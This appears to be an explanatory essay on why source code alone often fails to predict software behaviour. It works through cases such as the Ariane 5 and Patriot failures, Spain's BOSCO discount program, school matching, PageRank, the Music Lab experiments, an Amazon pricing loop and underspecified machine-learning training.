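On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Its guidance units ran software from Ariane 4, which converted a value related to horizontal speed into a whole number of at most 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4's flight path, and the engineers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and the conversion failed. The backup unit ran the same code and failed in the same way. A range analysis would have flagged the conversion if it had used Ariane 5's figures, but not if it had used Ariane 4's.

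On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary notation cannot represent 0.1 exactly, and the program's 24-bit value was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been on for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its clock was off by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky. The designers had expected a mobile battery that would run for only a few hours at a time. Candea's *Predictable Software* lists the build-up of numerical error among the ways long-running programs degrade. A reader of the code could have calculated this error by hand, but only if she had thought to consider a run of 100 hours.

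Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down whenever a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. It could also act again after the pilots had countered it. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, but the crews were also dealing with several other warnings set off by the same false reading. The software followed its rules throughout, but predicting the outcome would also have required an accurate account of how sensors fail and how people react.

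**Intact memory.** On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down without a command while cruising. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to US investigators' preliminary findings, reported in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In an alert to airlines quoted by AeroInside, Airbus located the weakness in one type of flight-control computer running software version L104. Aviation Daily's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that some 6,000 aircraft needed changes.

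EASA, the regulator, has been more cautious about the cause. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) ordered airlines to replace L104 before the next flight, mostly by going back to the previous version, L103+. The directive names a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The same is true of *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced it. The radiation explanation therefore comes from Airbus, and EASA's directives neither confirm nor contradict it.

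In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains how a software change can make a computer more sensitive to radiation. A particle can flip a single bit in a chip, and programs can be written to survive it. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of all critical data so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others. He suspects that L104 introduced a function without enough protection of this sort, but he calls this a guess, and the US investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

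The crossing has no such protection. If a flipped bit changes the stored pedestrian colour from red to green in state A, just before the program sets the lights, both sides have green for five seconds. The proof excluded that combination because no rule leads to it, but a flipped bit can change the stored colour without any rule being applied.

### When the code is enough

Code predicts behaviour well when the program has a small, closed interface, bounded stored data and fixed settings, and its surroundings stay within the specification. Engineers can establish most of the first three conditions by inspecting the program and its installation. The last depends on sensors, weather, pilots and memory chips. Beggs and Tucker (2018) make the same division in *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour*. Software has access only to a digital picture of the world,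 and its reliability depends on assumptions about the physical system behind that picture.

Engineers can turn some of these assumptions into code. Candea proposes "software fuses", filters that drop any input outside the range a program is designed to handle. Engineers can also replace an excessive value with the largest permitted one, which would have prevented the failed conversion on Ariane 5 whatever the flight path. Such checks don't catch a wrong reading that looks plausible. Boeing's revised MCAS therefore compares two sensors and stays off when they disagree too much, which protects the aircraft unless both sensors fail in the same way at once.

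## How can a few readable rules leave the output to the data?

A controller's stored values all come from its own earlier cycles, so a reader of the code can work out which values are possible. Other programs use records from people and organisations, although their rules can be as short as those of a pedestrian crossing. How hard one of their outputs is to predict depends largely on how many records can affect it. A record can affect an output if changing that record alone would change the output for at least some values of the other records. Whether a household gets a discount on its electricity bill may depend only on that household's record, while a page's position in a search ranking can depend on links anywhere on the web.

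### One household's record

In Spain, vulnerable households can get a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Suppliers check who qualifies with BOSCO, a program that the government put into service in November 2017. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a ruling by Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, describes how BOSCO works. A supplier enters the details of the applicant and the rest of the household, and BOSCO shows a green or red flag without giving reasons. The supplier has to follow the flag.

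Most of the income rule fits into a few lines. The limit depends on the IPREM, a reference income that the government sets. According to Telecinco's *Hasta un 57,5% de descuento en la luz* (2026), the figure for 2026 is 8,400 euros a year. BOSCO's own code is not public, but a program for this rule could look like this:

```
limit = IPREM × (1.5 + 0.3 × extra adults + 0.5 × children)
if the household has a special circumstance: limit = limit + IPREM
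if income <= limit: flag = green
otherwise: flag = red
```

A single adult qualifies with an income of up to 12,600 euros, and a couple with two children with up to 23,520. A special circumstance, such as a recognised disability of at least 33 per cent, raises the couple's limit to 31,920 euros. *Preguntas frecuentes*, MITECO's list of common questions, gives the same figure. Some households can qualify by other routes. For example, suppliers check the income of an officially recognised large family only if the family applies for the higher discount.

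All these rules concern one household at a time, so anyone with the rules, the IPREM and the household's record can work out the flag without anybody else's data. Civio, a Spanish non-profit that investigates public bodies, built a tool for this with the market regulator. *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (Civio, 2024) says that the tool lets anyone check whether they are entitled to the discount.

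BOSCO's output depends on government data from the Tax Agency and Social Security, which may be incomplete. According to the court that first heard Civio's case, when these databases hold too little information about an applicant, BOSCO reports that it cannot calculate a result, and the applicant has to supply documents. Someone who knows her exact income could therefore still be wrong about what BOSCO will show.

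Civio asked for the source code in September 2018. The government refused, but the transparency council made it release a functional description and a set of test cases. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) says that the organisation received dozens of calls from people BOSCO had wrongly turned down, and that the documents confirmed the program was rejecting eligible applicants. In court, Civio alleged in particular that BOSCO refused widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules do not require.

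The evidence for these errors is disputed. The first court held that the same documents showed how the program worked and whether it worked correctly, and it called Civio's allegation unfounded. But a functional description shows what the program should do, and test cases cover only the situations somebody thought of, so neither can prove that the code follows the regulation in every case.

*The social value of the freedom to study source code* (FSFE, 2026) retells a case from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch that is also hard to judge. BOSCO rejected a retired widow who, by that account, qualified regardless of her income. But the ministry describes the pension route as being for people with retirement or permanent-incapacity pensions, so it is unclear whether the program misapplied the rule or the account misstates it. Settling this would require the regulation, the code and the widow's record.

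On 11 September 2025, the Tribunal Supremo ruled that Civio should have the code. The case was about access, and the court reported the errors as Civio's claims. It reasoned that access would let people check whether the program follows the regulation, and noted that the code contains no applicants' personal data. The government could therefore publish P and keep D secret, and each applicant could supply her own record. Civio had not received the code by the end of 2025, according to its *Management Report 2025*.

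Even with BOSCO, answering some questions requires everyone's data. For example, nobody can tell from the code alone how many households get the discount, because that depends on every application.

### Everyone's choices

Many cities assign school places with deferred acceptance, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each student ranks the schools, and each school has a priority order of students. The program then does this:

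```
repeat until nobody has a new application to make:
    each student without a place applies to the next school on her list
    each school keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity,
        and rejects the others
```

A school can reject a student it kept in an earlier round if someone with higher priority applies, so all acceptances are provisional until the end.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo apply to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each. These are the lists:

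| Student | Preferences | School | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X, Z, Y | X | Ben, Ana, Cleo |
| Ben | Y, X, Z | Y | Cleo, Ben, Ana |
| Cleo | Z, Y, X | Z | Ana, Ben, Cleo |

All three apply to different schools in the first round, so Ana gets X, Ben gets Y and Cleo gets Z. Now suppose Cleo puts Y first instead. Y keeps Cleo and rejects Ben, who applies to X. X keeps Ben and rejects Ana, who ends up at Z. Ana has lost her first choice because of Cleo, who didn't apply to X in either case. In a city with thousands of students, such a chain can be very long, and Ana will not know most of the people in it.

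Nobody can tell from the code alone where Ana will go, but a reader can prove from it that the result is always stable. This means that any school a student prefers to her own is full of students with higher priority than hers. Suppose a student prefers some school to the one she got. She works down her list in order, so she must have applied there earlier and been rejected. The school was then full of students with higher priority. It has since replaced students only with others of higher priority, so everyone there at the end ranks above her. The proof works for any number of students and any lists.

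The program also always finishes, since no student applies to the same school twice. In 1981 Lester Dubins and David Freedman published a less obvious result, that no student can get a better place by submitting a false list. So Ana can safely rank the schools in the order she prefers, even though she can't predict which one will admit her.

Schools often give many students the same priority, and cities break these ties with random lottery numbers, so the assignment depends on r as well as D.

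An output can depend on much more data than it contains. If there are 1,000 students and 1,000 schools with one place each, specifying Ana's school takes about 10 bits. But her place can depend on the schools' priorities and on a thousand preference lists, each of which takes about 8,530 bits to write down. Similarly, the result of a two-candidate election is a single bit, but it depends on every vote.

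### The whole web

Early search engines looked for pages whose words matched the query, so a site owner could improve a page's match by editing that page alone. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, explains how owners exploited this by filling their pages with popular but irrelevant search words, often in the same colour as the background so that visitors would not see them.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, made this harder with PageRank, a score that depends on links from other pages. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score. In its usual form, the score of page p is

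score(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(q)/L(q)

where N is the number of pages, the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. One can picture a person who follows a random link on the current page 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. A page's score is the share of time this person spends there in the long run. Pages without links need an extra rule, which the following example avoids.

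Consider a web of four pages, in which A and C link to each other and so do B and D. Every page has a score of 0.25, because 0.15/4 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.0375 + 0.2125 = 0.25. Now the owner of C adds a link to B. C's score is then split between A and B, which gives

A = 0.0375 + 0.85 × C/2
C = 0.0375 + 0.85 × A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = 0.0534 + 0.36125 × A, so A is about 0.084. The same method gives the other scores. If the owner of D adds a link to A instead, the two halves of the web swap roles.

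| Page | Original links | With C to B | With D to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.084 | 0.416 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.416 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.109 | 0.391 |
| D | 0.250 | 0.391 | 0.109 |

Nobody has edited A, B or the formula in any of these cases, yet one link determines whether A scores five times as much as B or a fifth as much. The effect is large because the scores of A and C depend on each other. When C gives half of its score to B, A receives less and passes less back to C, which then passes less to A. B and D keep everything they receive from each other and gain what A and C lose.

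The computation is simple. A program can start with equal scores and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round reduces the total remaining error to at most 85 per cent of its previous value, so the scores settle whatever the links are. But an outsider lacks the list of links. MacKenzie points out that a page does not show which other pages link to it, and since nobody knows in advance where those pages are, finding them means crawling large parts of the web. He estimates that the web probably has more than a billion sites and more than fifty times as many pages.

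An applicant for the electricity discount can work out whether she qualifies by applying the published rules to her own record. PageRank's formula has been public since 1998, but the owner of a web page needs the records of other pages as well as her own to calculate its rank. Modern search results also depend on data other than links. MacKenzie gives the example of users who click a result and immediately come back, which suggests that the page did not have what they wanted.

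### How far one page can move the scores

The four-page example makes PageRank look more fragile than it is on a large web. In *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability* (2001), Ng, Zheng and Jordan proved a bound on how much the scores can change when people change the links on some of the pages. Add up the changes in all scores, ignoring whether they are increases or decreases. Then

total change ≤ 2/(1 − d) × (sum of the old scores of the edited pages)

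With d = 0.85, the total change is at most about 13.3 times the old scores of the edited pages.

The change is limited because a page can pass on only the score it has. If an edited page had the score s, its links carried 0.85 × s. Moving them takes at most that much from some pages and gives it to others, a combined change of at most 1.7 × s. Those pages then pass on at most 85 per cent of that change to the pages they link to, and so on. The changes add up to at most 1.7 × s × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + ...), or about 11.3 × s, slightly less than the published limit.

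The bound is useless in the four-page web. C had a score of 0.25, which gives a limit of about 3.3, but two sets of scores that each add up to 1 can't differ by more than 2 in total. The actual change was about 0.62. On a large web, most pages have tiny scores, so the bound is usually much more informative.

If we express scores as multiples of the average, a page that nobody links to has a score of 0.15, the lowest possible. However its owner changes its links, the total change in scores across the web is at most 13.3 × 0.15 = 2, twice the score of an average page. If the web has 50 billion pages, that is a negligible part of the total score.

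The limit grows with the number of edited pages, so it allows large changes by people who control many pages. Suppose someone owns a million pages that nobody links to and puts a single link on each, all to the same target. Each link gives the target 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 times the average score, so together they give it about 127,500 times the average.

### Near-ties

A search engine shows people the order of pages without their scores, and a tiny change can swap two pages whose scores are nearly equal. The bound guarantees that one page stays ahead of another only if the gap between their scores is larger than the greatest possible total change.

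For a single page that nobody links to, this change is at most 2, again in multiples of the average score. Fewer than half of all pages can score above 2, since otherwise the average would be above 1. The rest, more than half, score between 0.15 and 2. No two of these pages differ by more than 1.85, so the bound cannot guarantee the order of any two of them, even when only one of the least important pages changes.

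Moving a single link can cause such a reversal. If the owner of a page with no incoming links moves its only outgoing link from page E to page F, E loses 0.1275 and F gains 0.1275. Ignoring any knock-on effects, F overtakes E if it was less than 0.255 behind. Ranking first rather than second may matter a great deal to F's owner, although the scores have barely changed.

A reader who knows the scores can predict which pages will keep their positions. A page whose lead is a hundred times larger than any plausible change will keep its place, but pages with nearly equal scores may change order after the next crawl. The code doesn't contain the scores, so a reader can't make these predictions from the code alone.

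### Aggregation, thresholds, ranking and look-up tables

These programs rely on a few operations that are common in data-driven software and easy to read in code.

Aggregation combines many records into one number, for example by counting clicks or adding up link scores. A reader who has that number no longer needs the individual records. To predict the news site's front page, she needs a thousand totals but not the millions of clicks behind them.

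Thresholds turn small differences in input into large differences in output. A single adult in Spain with an income of 12,600 euros can get a 42.5 per cent discount on her electricity bill in 2026, while one with 12,601 euros gets nothing unless she qualifies in some other way. If her bill is 600 euros a year, all within the consumption limits for the discount, the extra euro costs her 255 euros. Someone reading the rule can see the threshold but can't work out a person's discount without knowing which side of it she falls on.

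Ranking makes each record's position depend on the other records, even if the program scores each one separately. Suppose a search engine scored pages only by how well their own words matched the query. The owner of a page could work out its score from the page alone, but not its position. The page could drop from first to tenth with no change to its text or score if nine others improved enough to overtake it.

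Look-up tables can contain the real rules. Consider a shop that sets its prices like this:

```
factor = the number in the table for this customer's postcode
price = base price × factor
```

The code shows that the price depends on the postcode, but not which postcodes have higher prices, or whether the difference is 1 per cent or 50. With 1,000 postcodes and 20 possible factors for each, the same two lines of code can go with any of 20^1000 different price lists. The IPREM is a table with a single entry. When the government raises it, more people qualify for the discount without any change to the code.

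In the extreme case, the stored data is itself a program. The source code of a Python interpreter specifies how to carry out any Python instruction, but what the computer does also depends on the program the interpreter is given. Similarly, many companies keep their business rules in tables, so an auditor who asks only for the source code may not receive the rules she wants to check.

### When more data makes an output steadier

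Aggregates are often much steadier than the records they come from, so an output that depends on more records is not necessarily harder to predict.

If 10,000 people have rated a product from one to five stars and one of them changes her rating, the average moves by at most 0.0004 stars. With only four ratings, one person could move it by a whole star. BOSCO's result for one household depends entirely on a single record, so someone who knows nothing about the household can only guess it. The total number of households that qualify is easier to predict. If a million households apply and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of qualifying, about 400,000 will qualify, with a typical error of about 500.

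This is a strong argument, and it explains why companies can plan around data they could never predict record by record. But it holds only if no single record has too much influence, as C did in the four-page web, and if the output is the aggregate itself, not a ranking or threshold based on it. If two products have average ratings of 4.312 and 4.311 from 10,000 people each, both averages are very steady, but the second product will move ahead if three people change their rating of it from one star to five.

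The records must also vary independently. If the government raises the IPREM or a factory closes, thousands of households cross the income limit at once, and the errors no longer cancel out. Ratings also stop being independent if the site shows people the current average before they give their own rating.

Steadiness also helps mainly people who have already seen the output. Someone who knows that the average was 4.31 yesterday can be fairly sure that it will be close to 4.31 today. A reader with only the code knows just that the average will be between one and five, even if there are ten million ratings.

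## What happens when the outputs change the data?

The news site with 1,000 articles shows the five most-read on its front page. Visitors are more likely to read an article they find there than one they have to search for, so a place on the page brings in more reads, and these help the article keep its place. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a program's outputs change the data from which it computes later outputs. The program shows some items, people react to them, the program stores the reactions, and the next ranking uses what it has stored. If t counts the rounds, the loop is

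y(t) = P(x(t), D(t), c, w, r(t))
D(t + 1) = D(t) plus people's reactions to y(t)

Someone with a full copy of the database can reproduce today's front page exactly, but next month's page depends on reactions that haven't happened yet. Publishing the data therefore helps people check past outputs more than it helps them predict future ones.

A thermostat is also part of a loop, since the heating changes the temperature that the program reads. That loop corrects itself, because a warm room makes the program switch the heating off. On the news page, however, an article that is ahead in reads tends to get further ahead.

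### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of such a loop is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. In the original version, someone draws a coloured ball from an urn at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. In terms of clicks, two items start with one click each, and each new user picks item A with probability

clicks on A / (clicks on A + clicks on B)

and otherwise picks item B. The first user picks either item with probability 1/2. If she picks A, it leads by two clicks to one, and the next user picks A with probability 2/3. The probability that both users pick A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the probability that both pick B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one click each.

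The same pattern holds for any number of users. Suppose n users make n new clicks, of which a go to A and b go to B. When we multiply the probabilities of their choices, the denominators are 2, 3, and so on up to n + 1. The numerators are 1 to a for A and 1 to b for B, whatever order the clicks come in. Each order therefore has probability a! × b!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(a! × b!) orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) whatever a and b are, so every division of the clicks is equally likely. As the number of users grows, A's final share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

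If 10,000 users ignored the counts and tossed coins, A's share would be between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 times in 100. In the urn, A's share ends in that range only about 2 times in 100.

The share does settle in any single run. If A has 60 of the first 100 clicks, it will probably end up with between 50 and 70 per cent. If it has 6,000 of the first 10,000, it will probably end up with between 59 and 61 per cent. Anyone who watches the counts can soon forecast the final share well, but someone who has only read the rule or watched an earlier run can't.

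### Eight runs of one music site

Real users have tastes and real items differ in quality, so the effect might be weaker than in the urn. Testing this requires running the same market several times from the same start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers, visited the site, which offered 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free.

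The site randomly assigned about a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, who also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same software and songs, and every count started at zero.

In the first of two experiments, 7,149 participants saw the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, 7,192 participants saw them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the program put the most downloaded songs at the top.

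To measure how much the worlds differed, Salganik and colleagues used each song's market share, its fraction of all downloads in a world. If m(i, j) is the share of song i in world j, then

u(i) = average of |m(i, j) − m(i, k)| over all pairs of worlds j and k
U = average of u(i) over all songs

Eight worlds make 28 pairs. With three worlds, a song with shares of 2, 5 and 8 per cent would have differences of 3, 3 and 6 points, and its u would be their average, 4 points. For comparison, many reruns of the Pólya urn would give a U of about 33 points, and reruns with 10,000 coin-tossing users would give about half a point.

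Even without influence, two groups of 700 people would download slightly different songs by chance. Salganik and colleagues therefore split the independent group in half at random, calculated U for the two halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. In both experiments, U was higher between worlds than between these halves, by more than chance could plausibly explain. The songs most popular in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds with influence, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

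U was also about 50 per cent higher in the second experiment than in the first. The original paper attributes this to the stronger signal, but Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, concede that the increase isn't statistically significant by common standards (p ≈ 0.06). The evidence that sorting made downloads more unequal is firmer. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has them all.

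| | Experiment 1 (random order) | Experiment 2 (most popular first) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |

A programmer can sort a list with one line of code, and someone reading it could reasonably guess that it would concentrate downloads on fewer songs. Predicting each song's share is much harder, even with good market research. Salganik and Watts measured the error by adding up the differences between predicted and actual shares over all 48 songs. In the second experiment, guessing that every song would get 1/48 of the downloads gave an average error of 0.77. Using the shares from the independent group reduced the error only to 0.65, or by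 16 per cent. Some of the remaining error must come from the limited size of the groups rather than from feedback.

They also ran a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, one independent group and two worlds. The independent group's shares reduced the error by 38 per cent, so the usefulness of market research varied a lot between experiments. Predicting the third experiment from the results of the second experiment's worlds was slightly worse than guessing 1/48 for every song.

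The researchers acknowledge that, unlike real markets, Music Lab had no advertising or critics, only 48 songs, and no way for participants to discuss them on the site. They suspect that social influence is much stronger in real markets. They also couldn't physically keep people in different worlds apart, though any information passed between worlds would probably have made them more alike and U smaller. Two other changes weaken the comparison between the first two experiments, as the layout changed along with the song order and the proportion of women rose from 36 to 74 per cent. The researchers doubt that the change in participants mattered much.

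### Can a false lead last?

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the loop more aggressively, with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they reversed the popularity rankings in two worlds by swapping the download counts of the most and least downloaded songs, the second and second-last, and so on. Later participants saw these false counts. At first, they downloaded the less appealing songs more often than the songs' appeal would justify. According to the paper's abstract, the false counts also weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced total downloads.

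*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed these data and drew a more optimistic conclusion. In every pair of songs where the swap had favoured the less appealing one, its advantage shrank during the experiment. Van de Rijt argues that, among later participants, the song originally at the top had already regained its lead over the one originally at the bottom. Its lead in their downloads was clear in one world (99 to 58), but the two songs were practically tied in the other (75 to 74).

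Van de Rijt found a similar correction in the original Music Lab data. For each world, he compared the ranking of songs by downloads with their ranking in the independent group. In the first experiment, the correlation rose in all eight worlds, from 0.57–0.69 in the first half of the downloads to 0.73–0.81 in the second. Samples from the independent group reached 0.79, so there was little left to correct. In the second experiment, the correlation rose in seven of the eight worlds. In the other world, a song that did not do especially well elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won everywhere else, and he acknowledges that this conflicts with his argument.

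His explanation also shows what is special about the urn. A lead for item A can last only if

probability that the next person picks A ≥ A's share of past picks

In the urn the two sides are always equal, so any share can persist. People who also consult their own taste usually respond less than proportionally to the counts. Van de Rijt cites an earlier field experiment on the funding site Kickstarter, in which he and his colleagues gave new projects zero, one or four donations. Projects that started with four went on to receive 1.91 times as many donations as those that started with one, whereas a proportional response would have produced four times as many.

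He illustrates the correction with an item that 15 per cent of people would choose independently but that 95 per cent of the first group happen to choose. If the groups are the same size and each later group's choices fall halfway between their own taste and the overall share they see, 55 per cent of the second group choose the item, and its overall share falls to 75 per cent. In the third group 45 per cent choose it, and the overall share falls to 65 per cent.

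The correction in this calculation is slow. The excess over 15 per cent halves only when the total number of people quadruples, so after a hundred groups the share is still about 24 per cent. If people gave 90 per cent of the weight to the counts, the total would have to grow about a thousandfold to halve the excess. This slowness matters more for a news article, which has perhaps a day to recover from a bad start, than for a song, which may have years.

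Slow correction may also explain why the researchers read the same data differently. Salganik and colleagues saw U level off and inferred that more participants would not have changed the results much, while van de Rijt thinks the worlds were still converging when the experiment stopped. Their measures also differ, since U compares market shares and van de Rijt compares ranks. A song can rank first in every world with 5 per cent of the downloads in one and 15 per cent in another.

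Van de Rijt then ran his own experiment, which lasted long enough for the shares to settle. People chose between two options in each of seven questions, and the option that people preferred when choosing independently won in every trial. But his argument assumes that people can easily find the unpopular options, and he excludes cases such as limited shelf space. The news site's front page is such a case, because it shows only five of the 1,000 articles. If visitors read only what is on the page, the first five articles stay there for ever, however good the others are.

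### Two programs and a book about flies

In a feedback loop, the reaction can come from another program instead of from people. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described a case on Amazon, where two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. When a member of his laboratory looked it up, the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out two rules from the daily price changes:

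```
profnath:    price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price
bordeebook:  price = 1.270589 × profnath's price
```

Profnath's rule makes sense for a seller who wants to slightly undercut the competition. The reason for bordeebook's rule is less obvious, but Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more to make a profit.

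Neither rule makes a price grow by itself. If bordeebook had kept its price at $50, profnath would have charged $49.92 indefinitely. If profnath had stayed at $49.92, bordeebook would have charged $63.43. Together, however, they multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

Profnath adjusted its price once a day and bordeebook followed some hours later, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled about every three days. At that rate, a $135 book costs $23.7 million after 51 days. If bordeebook had used a factor of 1.001 instead, the product of the two sellers' factors would have been slightly less than 1, and both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero.

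Anyone who knew both rules and one price could have predicted the later prices. Starting from profnath's $1,730,045.91 and applying the rules in turn, bordeebook's third price comes to about $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds from there give about $23,698,700, less than $50 from the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. So a feedback loop can be predictable. Music Lab was hard to predict because the reactions came from thousands of people rather than from a single multiplication, as they did here. Prediction was difficult for profnath's owner because half of the loop was in somebody else's program.

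Eisen never saw either program's code, and his two rules describe only the prices he observed. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, as its rule required. Anderson (2011) reports in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. The old multipliers don't produce that price from $106.23, so somebody had probably changed a setting or entered a price by hand.

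Eisen notes that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. If profnath's program had capped its price at $500, a reader of the code could have been sure the price would never exceed that, without knowing anything about bordeebook.

### Drift and performative prediction

The data can also drift, meaning that its distribution changes over time for reasons unrelated to the program's outputs. For example, people search for umbrellas in a wet month, a new band becomes fashionable, or a site attracts older visitors. In performative prediction, by contrast, a prediction changes the outcome it is about, so the distribution depends on what the program has predicted.

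Music Lab has examples of both. In the second experiment, where most participants were teenagers, the acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the lower half in six of the eight worlds. In the third experiment, with older participants, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. If a real site's audience aged similarly, the ballad would probably rise in the ranking, which would be drift. The differences among worlds with the same kind of audience were performative. A list that puts the most popular songs first is in effect a forecast of what the next visitor will like, and it makes her more likely to listen to those songs.

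Some predictions work against themselves instead. Suppose that a swimming pool publishes a forecast of tomorrow's visitors, and that people stay away when they expect a crowd, so that

visitors = 900 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 900 brings 450 people. If the program then forecasts 450, 675 people come, and if it forecasts 675, about 562 come. The forecasts settle at 600, the only forecast that would prove correct. If people reacted more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.5, a forecast of 500 would bring 300 people, the next forecast would bring 540, and the one after that would bring 252. Each update multiplies the distance from the self-fulfilling forecast by 0.5 in the first case and by 1.2 in the second, and reverses its direction. As with the two booksellers, the errors grow if the factor is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. A reader can't find this factor in the forecasting code,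 because it describes how swimmers react to the forecast.

With drift, maintainers can usually improve the predictions by updating the program with newer data, although it is always a little behind. With performative prediction, an update changes the behaviour that the program predicts, and frequent updates can make the errors worse, as with the pool. High accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ranking a song first may cause the downloads that make the prediction look right.

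If downloads of a song double after it moves to the top of a company's list, the company often can't tell from its own records whether the song has become fashionable or people are simply clicking on whatever is at the top. To find out, it can hide the ranking from a random group of users, as Music Lab did with its independent group. If downloads double in that group too, the ranking is probably not the cause.

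## What changes when the program's rules are learned from data?

In all the programs discussed so far, people wrote the rule, and stored data supplied the numbers it worked on. In machine learning, people write a program that computes the rule from examples. Someone can read all of that program and still not know which rule it will produce.

### Two programs and a file

A learned system consists of a training program, an inference program and a file that connects them. For a language model, the training program looks roughly like this:

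```
w = random numbers generated from a seed
repeat many times:
    take some passages from the training text
    error = how badly the model, using w, guesses each next token
    change every number in w slightly so that error falls
save w to a file
```

The inference program, which answers people's requests, is just as short:

```
load w from the file
repeat until the answer is complete:
    compute a score for every possible next token from w and the text so far
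    choose a token and add it to the text
```

Both programs use the same scoring formula, which mostly multiplies numbers from w by numbers computed from the text and adds up the results. In nanoGPT, a teaching implementation by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, this formula takes about 300 lines of Python and the training loop another 300, though a large library does the arithmetic. The same code can load any of four versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. These versions range from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights.

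Newer open models are much larger. Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba released in 2025, has 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 470 gigabytes, while 600 lines of code fit into about 25 kilobytes. A person reading one weight per second would need about 7,400 years to finish.

Let T be the training code, E the training examples, h the training settings (such as the number of repetitions) and s the seed. Then w = T(E, h, s), and the formula for the output becomes

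y = P(x, D, c, T(E, h, s), r)

A reader who has both programs but not the examples knows very little about w. If she gets the examples too, she still lacks h and s. These may seem minor, since the seed s only determines the random numbers that training starts from and then changes.

### When the training data are not enough

Suppose a spam filter has two inputs, free and prize. Each is 1 if an email contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. The filter computes

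score = a × free + b × prize

and blocks the email if the score is above 0.5. In the training emails, every spam message contains both words and no other message contains either. Training pushes the score of spam towards 1, so it settles when a + b = 1, which is true of infinitely many pairs of weights.

The starting numbers determine which pair training produces. Because the two words always occur together, each training step changes a and b by the same amount. If they start at 0.8 and 0, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. If they start at 0 and 0.8, they end at 0.1 and 0.9. The two resulting filters have the same code and the same training emails, and both are right about every email of the kind they were trained on. But when a friend writes "Are you free on Friday?", the first filter gives the email a score of 0.9 and blocks it, while the second gives it 0.1 and lets it through.

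In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind that the developers kept out of training. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations. The spam filter has two unknowns and one equation. Large neural networks often have far more weights than training examples.

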